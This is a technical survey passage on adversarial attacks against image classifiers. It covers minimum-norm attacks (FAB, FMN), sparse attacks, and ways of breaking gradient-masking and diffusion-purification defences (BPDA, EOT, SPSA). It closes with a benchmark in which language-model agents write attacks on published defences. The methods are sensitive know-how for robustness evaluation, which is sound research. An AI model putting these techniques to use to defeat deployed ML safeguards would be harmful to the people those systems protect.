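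Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the misclassified image nearest the original. At each iteration, it approximates the classifier's decision boundary as linear and projects both the current image and the original onto it. The next image is a weighted average of the two projections, which draws the search towards the part of the boundary nearest the original. When FAB finds a misclassified image, it steps back towards the original and continues searching. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports better average results than the attacks available at the time. The method can minimise perturbations measured in the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm.

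FAB takes few steps, but each one requires a lot of computation. Every projection must keep the pixels within their valid range, and comparing all the wrong classes requires a gradient for each of them. A targeted version linearises the boundary with one class at a time, then keeps the smallest perturbation found across several classes. The Brendel–Bethge attack also follows the boundary, but it must start from an image the classifier already assigns to another class.

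### Separating direction from size

DDN (decoupling direction and norm) replaces the boundary calculation with a rule for the perturbation's length. Each iteration takes a gradient step on cross-entropy to choose a direction, then rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the perturbed image fools the classifier, ε shrinks by a fixed percentage; otherwise it grows by the same percentage.

The rescaling limits DDN to the l2 norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, argue that forcing the perturbation to a set length prevents the attack from exploring nearby points, especially under sparse norms. Their attack, FMN, allows perturbations of any length up to ε. It uses the margin loss, chooses its own initial ε, and changes ε in smaller steps as the run goes on.

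FMN starts with δ = 0. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Compute the margin M and its gradient g at x + δ.
2. Update the radius:
   - if the classifier is right and the run has found no adversarial example yet, set ε to ‖δ‖ + |M| / ‖g‖_q;
   - if the classifier is right but the run has succeeded before, multiply ε by 1 + γ;
   - if the classifier is wrong, store δ if it is the smallest success so far, then multiply ε by 1 − γ, or use the smallest successful size if that is lower.
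3. Add α g / ‖g‖₂ to δ.
4. Project δ onto the ball of radius ε and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

The first radius rule is the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. Its norm ‖g‖_q is l1 when the attack measures perturbations in l-infinity, l2 for l2, and l-infinity for l1. Both γ and the step size α fall along a cosine curve. For γ, with K iterations in total, the formula is:

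γ_k = γ_K + ½ (γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

This made-up example traces one image through an l2 run of ten iterations, with γ falling from 0.1 to 0. It assumes every gradient step is long enough to take the perturbation to the edge of the current ball. The gradient's length is 2.0 in the first iteration and 1.5 in the second.

| Iteration | Size of δ | Margin | Prediction | γ | New ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
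| 1 | 0 | −0.90 | right | not used | 0 + 0.90/2.0 = 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.450 | −0.12 | right | not used | 0.450 + 0.12/1.5 = 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.06 | wrong | 0.079 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | −0.03 | right | 0.065 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.05 | wrong | 0.050 | 0.494 |
| 6 | 0.494 | 0.02 | wrong | 0.035 | 0.477 |
| 7 | 0.477 | −0.01 | right | 0.021 | 0.487 |
| 8 | 0.487 | 0.01 | wrong | 0.010 | 0.482 |

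If the last two iterations fail, FMN returns 0.487. A perturbation of size 0.488 failed in iteration 4, but a slightly smaller one succeeded in iteration 8 because the gradient steps in between had turned δ towards a nearer part of the boundary. The oscillating radius is useful because it keeps the search close to the boundary while the direction improves.

FMN can also start from an image of another class. It then uses a ten-step binary search along the line between the two images to find a point near the boundary, and continues from there.

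Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four earlier attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. They tuned each attack's settings and allowed it at least 1,000 forward passes. They report that FMN found smaller perturbations and converged faster for l0, l1 and l-infinity, and that its results were comparable to those of the best existing attacks for l2, where DDN was already available.

Scionis and colleagues later used FMN's idea to turn APGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGD_min. Like FMN, APGD_min takes its first radius from the linear estimate, then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure. It scales the step size in proportion to the radius. At APGD's checkpoints, it can halve the step size and resume from the best adversarial example so far.

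### Tuning FMN for each model

FMN needs no budget and no search over c, but its results still depend on the step size. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the attack so that an evaluator can swap the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. It also replaces the l2-normalised gradient with PGD's steepest-ascent step.

They combined each of three losses (cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR) with plain gradient steps under either of two schedules, with Adam, or with its variant AdaMax, which gives 12 configurations. For each configuration and model, they ran 32 trials to find settings that minimised the median perturbation. The first eight trials were spread across the possible settings. The rest used Bayesian optimisation, in which a regression model fitted to the results so far proposes the next settings to try.

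Mura and colleagues tested nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models under the l-infinity norm, using 1,000 images not used for tuning. On every model, the configuration that ranked first in tuning reduced robust accuracy at the usual budget to 1.9 to 3.9 points below the level reached by default FMN. For all nine CIFAR-10 models, the top configuration used the DLR loss.

Better settings seem to account for more of this gain than the change of loss does. On three CIFAR-10 models, the top three configurations included two that kept FMN's plain gradient steps and cosine schedule, one with the margin loss and one with DLR, which allows a direct comparison.

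| Model | Default FMN | Tuned, margin loss | Tuned, DLR | Better of two APGD runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-106-16 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.2% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 63.5% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 61.0% |

With the margin loss unchanged, tuning and the new step rule lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.1 points. Replacing the margin loss with DLR lowered accuracy by another 0.3 to 1.3 points. On the other six models, no version that combined the margin loss with tuning and the new step rule reached the top three, so the choice of loss may matter more for those models.

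The comparison with APGD is closer than Mura and colleagues' summary suggests. They report that tuned FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but they compare whichever of three FMN configurations did best on the test images with the better of two APGD runs. The FMN configuration ranked first in tuning beat APGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four. On ImageNet it won on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. A fixed-budget attack such as APGD has an advantage in this test because it can use its whole run to search at the perturbation budget being evaluated.

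FMN also provides the rest of the curve. To get distances from APGD, Mura and colleagues ran it in a binary search over budgets from 0 to 32/255. On 128 CIFAR-10 images, APGD reached a median distance of 0.054 after four runs, which took about 15 seconds. Tuned FMN reached 0.053 in about 5 seconds. The difference in distance means little, because even after five runs the binary search had narrowed each distance only to an interval of 1/255, or 0.004.

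Those 5 seconds do not include tuning, which took about 263 seconds for one configuration. At that rate, trying all 12 would take about 50 minutes per model. An evaluator tunes only once per model, so the extra time matters less when the test set is large.

### The l1 norm and the pixel range

Under an l1 budget, a linear score changes most per unit of budget when the attacker alters the value with the largest gradient. Pixel values are bounded, so each can move by at most 1, and using all of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12 means changing at least 12 values. The best attack on a linear classifier therefore moves the value with the largest gradient as far as it can go, then the value with the next largest, until the budget runs out. A step that changes all the values equally, as in l-infinity PGD, wastes most of an l1 budget on values with smaller gradients.

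The pixel range also complicates the projection. Suppose a gradient step would raise two values by 1.5 and 0.6, the l1 budget is 1, and the first value can rise by only 0.5. Projecting onto the l1 ball subtracts 0.55 from each change, leaving 0.95 and 0.05. Clipping to the pixel range then gives 0.5 and 0.05, which uses only 0.55 of the budget. The closest point that satisfies both constraints is 0.5 and 0.5, which uses the full budget.

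The exact joint projection of a proposed change v has a simple form:

z_i = clip(sign(v_i) · [|v_i| − λ]₊, l_i, u_i)

The limits l_i and u_i are how far each value can move down and up. If clipping alone keeps the changes within the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise, a one-dimensional search finds the λ that uses the budget exactly. In the example, λ is 0.1.

For l1, APGD_min uses an exact projection of this kind. It also updates only some of the values at each step and omits momentum.

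### How concentrated l1 perturbations need to be

Attacks under l1 tend to make large changes to a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much the attacks depend on these large changes. They capped the change to any single value by including the cap in the limits l_i and u_i of the joint projection. They then ran APGD, FMN and an older l1 attack called SLIDE with caps between 2/255 and 64/255, and without a cap. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

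On models without adversarial training, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. At the selected caps, the median combination kept 97% of its success rate, while the largest change to any value fell by 80%. The perturbations also spread across nearly three times as many values, according to a measure that equals n when n values change by the same amount.

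The table shows some of the results, with a budget of 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 20 for ImageNet. Each success rate is a share of the images that the model originally classified correctly.

| Model | Attack | Tightest adequate cap | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD | 16/255 | 96.04% | 92.65% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | FMN | 2/255 | 92.22% | 89.87% |
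| ResNet-50, ImageNet | APGD | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | APGD | 4/255 | 63.50% | 67.25% |
| Adversarially trained for several norms, CIFAR-10 | APGD | 64/255 | 12.14% | 11.96% |
| Adversarially trained for l-infinity, ImageNet | APGD | none | 20.79% | 20.79% |

An attack has to work within the cap throughout optimisation. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Shirian and colleagues also ran the attacks without a cap and clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255. APGD's success rate was 46.72%, about 45 points lower than when it optimised under the cap, and FMN's was 3.83%, about 88 points lower. FMN loses more because its perturbations end close to the decision boundary, so removing any part of them tends to restore the correct prediction.

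The uncapped search on ViT-B/16 was weak. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the true success rate cannot rise when the cap tightens. APGD broke 63.50% of the images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped run missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images. If 78.75% is the baseline, the cap of 4/255 keeps only 85% of the success rate and would not qualify.

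Attacks may also have retained much of their success on standard models partly because the budgets were generous. If an image can be misclassified at an l1 distance of 1, a cap could triple the required distance without affecting success at a budget of 4. Comparing the smallest l1 distances with and without the cap would show this increase. On adversarially trained models, the budget exceeds the required distance by less, and the results varied more. APGD lost more than 5% of its success rate under every cap on the two models trained for l-infinity robustness. This is expected, because such training teaches a model to resist small changes spread over many values.

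### Counting changed pixels

The gradient of the l0 norm is zero wherever it exists, because making a non-zero change slightly larger or smaller leaves the number of changes the same. The attacker also has to choose which pixels to alter, and there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by finding an l2 perturbation and pruning the changes that contributed least. FMN takes an ordinary gradient step and keeps only the largest changes. Sigma-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

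Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, so the sum is close to a count but has a usable gradient. Sigma-zero minimises it together with the margin-based loss. It also sets changes below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold after a success and lowering it after a failure.

All these methods use the gradient to predict the effect of very large changes, but a linear approximation is reliable only for changes much smaller than turning a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures this error on nine robust CIFAR-10 models. Midway through a search, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two models trained against sparse attacks, it was negative.

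The attack introduced there, gradient-guided random search (GRS), therefore uses the gradient only for suggestions. It works with a fixed number of pixels k, each of which may take any colour. Starting from k random pixels, each step swaps some of them for others:

1. Draw the pixels to add at random, favouring those with a large predicted effect, but only loosely.
2. Draw the pixels to restore, favouring more strongly those that seem to contribute least.
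3. Set each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, according to the sign of the gradient.
4. Run the model on the result, and keep the swap only if the loss has improved.

After proposing a pixel, GRS does not propose it again until it accepts a swap or runs out of candidates. With k = 20, it initially swaps 16 pixels at a time, falling to one or two near the end.

The last step matters most. When GRS accepted every swap, the share of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. A simplified model in the same paper may explain why. In it, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attack, which changes 20 pixels and needs 10 of those to be helpful, and the gradient carries no information. An attack that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million tries, whereas one that keeps only improvements needs around 300 steps.

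Sparse-AutoAttack is the existing standard for this kind of attack. It combines two versions of sPGD, a gradient attack that accepts every step, with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. The table gives robust accuracy after 10,000 iterations of each attack.

| Model | Pixels | Better sPGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Sigma-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% |
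| CIFAR-10, trained for l-infinity (Wang) | 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for l2 (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (Wong) | 50 | 10.6% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% |

Across 18 such settings, GRS was stronger than the ensemble by a statistically significant margin on eight, level on nine and weaker on one, the Sehwag model. It used less than half the ensemble's maximum computation. GRS also misses some images that other attacks break, so pooling its successes with those of sparse-AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy on XCiT to 23.4%.

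Sigma-zero does poorly on CIFAR-10 because the test, which sets a fixed limit of k changed pixels, does not suit it. After fooling the classifier within that limit, sigma-zero keeps reducing the number of changed pixels, which cannot improve its score. However, one run gives the smallest count it found for each image, while GRS would have to run again for every value of k.

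## Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The gradient is unreliable for the large pixel changes that sparse attacks make, and some defences make it just as unreliable for small changes. PGD, APGD and most minimum-norm attacks can fail against these defences even though adversarial examples are plentiful.

### Masking, robustness and bad tuning

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines gradient masking as a lack of useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. Masking can arise by accident during training. The paper uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes masking unavoidable.

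An attack can fail because the image has no adversarial example within the budget, in which case every attack on it fails. It can also fail because it is badly tuned, and then a different step size, more steps or another loss will make it succeed with the gradients the model provides. If it fails because the model masks its gradients, the attacker has to repair the gradient, replace it or do without it.

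There is no clear boundary between gradient masking and a poorly tuned attack. Ordinary PGD broke the logit-pairing networks, but only with thousands of restarts. Imbalanced gradients are another borderline case.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation that has no derivative. Numerical instability has the same effect, for example when very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. A slight change to the value usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

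Randomised defences give a different gradient each time. Xie and colleagues resize a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pad it with zeros to 331 by 331 at a random position. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and a perturbation that works for one combination may fail for another.

Exploding and vanishing gradients arise when a defence runs many computations in sequence, because backpropagation multiplies their derivatives together. Over 100 stages, a gradient that shrinks to 80% of its size at each stage falls to about two ten-billionths of its original size, while one that grows by 20% at each stage becomes about 80 million times larger. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, is such a defence. Before classifying an image, it uses a generative model, which has learned which images are probable, to move the image pixel by pixel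 towards a more probable one nearby. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

### A stand-in on the backward pass

*Obfuscated Gradients* introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, for defences that contain an operation without a usable derivative. Each iteration works as follows:

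1. Run the image through the real defence and the classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Propagate the gradient back through the classifier in the usual way.
3. At the troublesome operation, use the derivative of a smooth function that has similar outputs.
4. Take a PGD step with the result.

Many defences clean the image without changing it much, so the simplest stand-in for the defence when computing gradients is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. If a defence rounds colour values to multiples of 0.25, for example, both 0.40 and 0.39 become 0.5, and the true derivative at 0.40 is zero. With the identity as a stand-in, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at 0.5 instead. If that gradient indicates that a lower value would help the attack, three steps of 0.01 take the original value to 0.37, which the defence rounds to 0.25. The perturbation of 0.03 then changes the classifier's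 input by 0.25, more than eight times as much.

For thermometer encoding, the stand-in for level k of l is a ramp:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding the ramp up gives the true thermometer code. The paper prints the relation with rounding down, which would give zero almost everywhere. The ramp replaces the encoding only on the backward pass. Using a stand-in on both the forward and backward passes made the attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective and made the attack on PixelDefend fail completely.

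Buckman and colleagues had reported 50% robust accuracy for thermometer encoding at an l-infinity budget of 0.031, and 80% in combination with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and did not withstand a stronger one. In the original evaluation, a black-box attack using images made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. This was a warning sign that the white-box attack was weak, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

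### Averaging over randomness

Against a random defence, the attacker can maximise the average loss over its random choices r. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of n draws gives an estimate:

∇ E[L(f_r(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ L(f_r(x)), summed over n random draws of r

This method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It needs n fresh draws at every step, which multiplies the computation per step by n. Xie and colleagues had tested their resizing defence with an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They thought attacking many more patterns was computationally impossible. EOT samples from the 12,528 patterns instead of covering them all. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

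The same approach defeated stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. If a defence is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also proposes a change of variables for attacking defences that clean the image by a long optimisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the cleaning step leaves h(z) unchanged. The attacker can then compute the gradient with respect to z without differentiating through the optimisation.

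The paper applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the methods defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | recodes colour values | 0% |
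| Input transformations | compresses or rebuilds the image | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random neurons | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | varies image size and position | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects images with unusual neighbours | 5% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a probable one | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a generated one | 55% |
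| Adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | also trains on another network's examples | 15% |

Datasets and budgets differ between the rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The last two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks did not refute the claims made for them. The attack on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded. The defence's generator can produce adversarial images, which a perfect version of the defence would pass on unchanged. The actual defence's search for a replacement image is imperfect and alters these images, and BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images.

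### Searching without gradients

An attacker can also measure how the loss responds to changes in the image, without using backpropagation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case where this works better than backpropagation. Rounding an undefended network's logits very finely makes the gradient zero or undefined everywhere, but comparing the outputs at two points a short distance apart still shows which way the loss rises.

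Comparing pairs of points for each pixel value separately would take thousands of forward passes per step. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, changes all the values at once. Uesato and colleagues used it to test defences in 2018. Each draw picks a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, and the gradient estimate is the average over n draws of:

v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / 2c

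If the loss is linear with gradient g, the finite difference along a random sign pattern v equals g·v. Multiplying this by v and averaging over all sign patterns gives exactly g, because the cross terms between different pixel values cancel. With few draws, they cancel only partly. For 3,072 pixel values and 1,000 draws, the error is typically about 1.75 times as long as the gradient, and the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with it. This is accurate enough to increase the loss, but each step takes 2,000 forward passes. Measuring the difference over a distance c also lets the attacker get past small bumps and flat patches where an attack using the local gradient would get stuck.

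Square Attack, published in 2020, is a random search that does not estimate gradients. At each step it changes the colours in a randomly placed square, within the perturbation budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. Discontinuities in the model do not affect this rule, but the attack needs many forward passes.

If a gradient-free attack succeeds where PGD failed, PGD overestimated the model's robustness. If it also fails, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because gradient-free attacks are usually weaker than a gradient attack with good gradients. Transferring examples from a substitute network is an even weaker check. Tramèr and colleagues note that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

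### Thirteen defences re-tested in 2020

By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to circumvent all thirteen of the defences they chose from leading conferences, reducing most to the accuracy of a baseline model. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

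One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all by Xiao and colleagues, masks gradients on purpose. After each layer, it keeps only the largest activations, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps. On CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues claimed that networks with this change had robust accuracies of 13.1% after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training. Their gradient attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and their black-box tests used only transferred examples.

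Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated sharply and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the difference between the top logits along a random direction and saw a series of plateaus, with jumps after changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient therefore reflected only the slope of the current plateau. To get a more useful direction, they estimated the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations around the image, with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget, and used it in place of the gradient for 100 attack steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

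The paper classes this as a black-box attack, although its formula averages backpropagated gradients. In either form, the attack measures the loss over a region as wide as the perturbation budget and requires two million evaluations per image. The defence had also cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, which alone would have left a substantial share of the images correctly classified.

An attack with better gradients can still fail if its loss is poorly chosen. The defence *The Odds are Odd* adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift more than they would for an ordinary image. Roth and colleagues, who designed it, claimed that it detects 71.4% of adversarial images. They had already attacked it using PGD with EOT, without much success. Tramèr and colleagues found that the problem was the attack's loss. The detector catches both the abnormally confident images that PGD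 produces and the images from minimum-norm attacks, which end near the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction.

One attack chose an unaltered image from another class and minimised the squared distance between that image's logits and those of the attacked image. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the results, or 10% in a version with ten noise sources. Averaging the loss over the detector's noise reduced detection to 0%.

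### Diffusion models as image cleaners

Later purification defences use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure, published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with the diffusion model. The process is random and very deep, so it can produce both random and vanishing gradients. Storing every intermediate result for backpropagation also takes a lot of memory.

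*DiffAttack* (2023) gives these reasons for AutoAttack's failure on such defences. Its attack computes the gradient in segments to save memory, and adds a loss term that makes the reconstruction deviate from its normal path. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) finds that a common shortcut, taking the gradient from a process with fewer denoising steps, gives a different result from the exact gradient. It also finds that PGD with EOT succeeds on more images than AutoAttack. *ADBM* (2024) still judges the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. Its own attack computes the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and averages over many random draws.

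According to *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), EOT itself can fail here because different random purifications of one image may require incompatible changes. If half of them require raising a pixel value and half require lowering it, the average gradient is close to zero. *DiffHammer* therefore concentrates the attack on the purifications that are easiest to break.

They also criticise tests that run each attacked image through the defence only once. If the classifier gets an image wrong in 5% of random draws, the attack will usually fail a single test, but an attacker who can submit the image 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, likewise attribute much of purification's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and single-draw tests. They argue that a correct gradient attack steers the diffusion model itself,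 so that its outputs are no longer natural images. In their experiments, purification collapses when the test allows for randomness and resubmission.

Attacks outside the usual threat model defeat defences most completely. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack from *DiffBreak* reduced the accuracy of two diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. The attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceptual similarity instead of a pixel norm. *TARO* proposes a purifier that does better, but the test used only 64 images, and no independent group designed an attack for the new purifier.

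Some accuracy remains under norm-bounded attacks. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of the defence proposed in *Robust Evaluation*, in which PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy to about 20%. Purifying 100 images with this defence takes over an hour on one graphics processor, which limits how thoroughly anyone can attack it. Attacks with better gradients disproved the early robustness claims, but it is still uncertain how much of the remaining accuracy reflects real robustness.

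### Compression that partly held up

Räber and colleagues mainly studied lossy compression, a much faster kind of purifier. It discards detail that people hardly notice, which may include the perturbation. Some learned compression models also fill in plausible texture when they rebuild the image, a property called realism. The table shows the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier behind several compression models, after ten steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, and CRDR's realism is adjustable.

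| Compression model | No attack | True gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |

The compression model Hyperprior appeared almost invulnerable to PGD only because it masked its gradients. Replacing its gradient with random noise hardly changed the result, so the true gradient was no more useful to the attack than noise. The most effective replacement was the gradient of a separate network trained to imitate Hyperprior.

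On CRDR, by contrast, true gradients work better than either stand-in, so they are clearly of some use. But ten steps were too few: on 5,000 images, going from 10 to 400 steps lowered the accuracy of the high-realism version from 36.10% to 19.22%, and that of the low-realism version from 16.24% to 7.68%. Going from 200 to 400 steps accounted for less than a point of either fall, so the attack had nearly converged.

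Part of CRDR's robustness therefore survived the adaptive attacks, and the realistic version kept more of it. Accuracy falls to 1.30% at a budget of 16/255, from which Räber and colleagues infer that the robustness at smaller budgets is genuine. This inference is too strong, because a model can mask the few adversarial examples close to an image and still fail against attacks that search further away, where there are many. Nearly all their attacks also used cross-entropy, which is often weaker than the margin loss. In any case, CRDR adds little as a practical defence, since it reduced the accuracy of all eleven leading robust models it was placed in front of.

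### The reinforcement-learning claim

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) reported that training classifiers with reinforcement learning makes them resist gradient attacks. During training, the network samples a class from its predicted probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. Half the time, a uniformly random class replaces the sampled one.

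This resembles ordinary training because the loss is cross-entropy on a random subset of the images. It equals −log p_y when the drawn class is the true one and zero otherwise. With ten classes, an image enters that subset with probability 0.05 + 0.5 p_y, so images that the network classifies confidently and correctly count up to eleven times as much as those it gets badly wrong.

The figures below are CIFAR-10 accuracies for a small convolutional network. In the versions with adversarial training, the training attack was single-step FGSM.

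| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Transfer from the supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| APGD, targeted | 13.58% | 13.73% | 21.77% | 35.4% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

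Without adversarial training, a 51-point lead under PGD shrinks to 1.3 points under APGD and 0.4 under Square Attack. Adversarial examples made on the supervised network reduce accuracy to 8.29%, far lower than PGD does when applied directly. Zou and colleagues accept that this kind of training hides adversarial examples without removing them.

The PGD test was also weak. Its l2 budget of 7.0 is 14 times the usual one and large enough to move every colour value by 32 levels, yet the attack failed on 5% of images even against the undefended network. On the reinforcement-trained network, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, which suggests that the attack kept overshooting and turning back. APGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, removed nearly all of that network's advantage using the same cross-entropy loss. Much of the apparent robustness may therefore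 come from PGD's fixed step size, and the gradients may be more useful to an attacker than the paper suggests.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training beats the supervised baseline under every attack in the table, by 11 to 14 points under APGD and Square Attack. Zou and colleagues did not design an adaptive attack against the combined method, so it is unknown whether the lead would survive one, and they say such attacks may reveal further weaknesses. The supervised baseline is also weak, because its single-step adversarial training brought no benefit under PGD and it trained for only 100 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for the reinforcement version. Both versions use TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against stable outputs. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES can mask gradients under some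 training settings.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Designing an attack for each defence takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the work cannot be automated. Yao and colleagues challenged this in 2021 with a system that searches automatically through combinations of losses, attack algorithms and modifications to the network, such as replacing a non-differentiable layer. It keeps the combination that fools the network on the most images. The search can only find attacks that can be built from the components it is given.

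A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested this on 75 defences. Researchers had published the code for 51 of them with their papers, and the other 24 were clean rewrites from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if its attack cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered images.

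An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real defences. (The paper's text gives the count as 6 of 51, which is closer to 12%, and a figure caption gives 9.) With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 11 of the real defences (about 21%) but only 13 of the exercises. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence did not help significantly.

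The agent worked through four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run as a function from image to class probabilities. It made 22 of these differentiable, got a working FGSM attack on 13, and completed a successful multi-step attack on 11. Old software caused many of the early failures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not contain.

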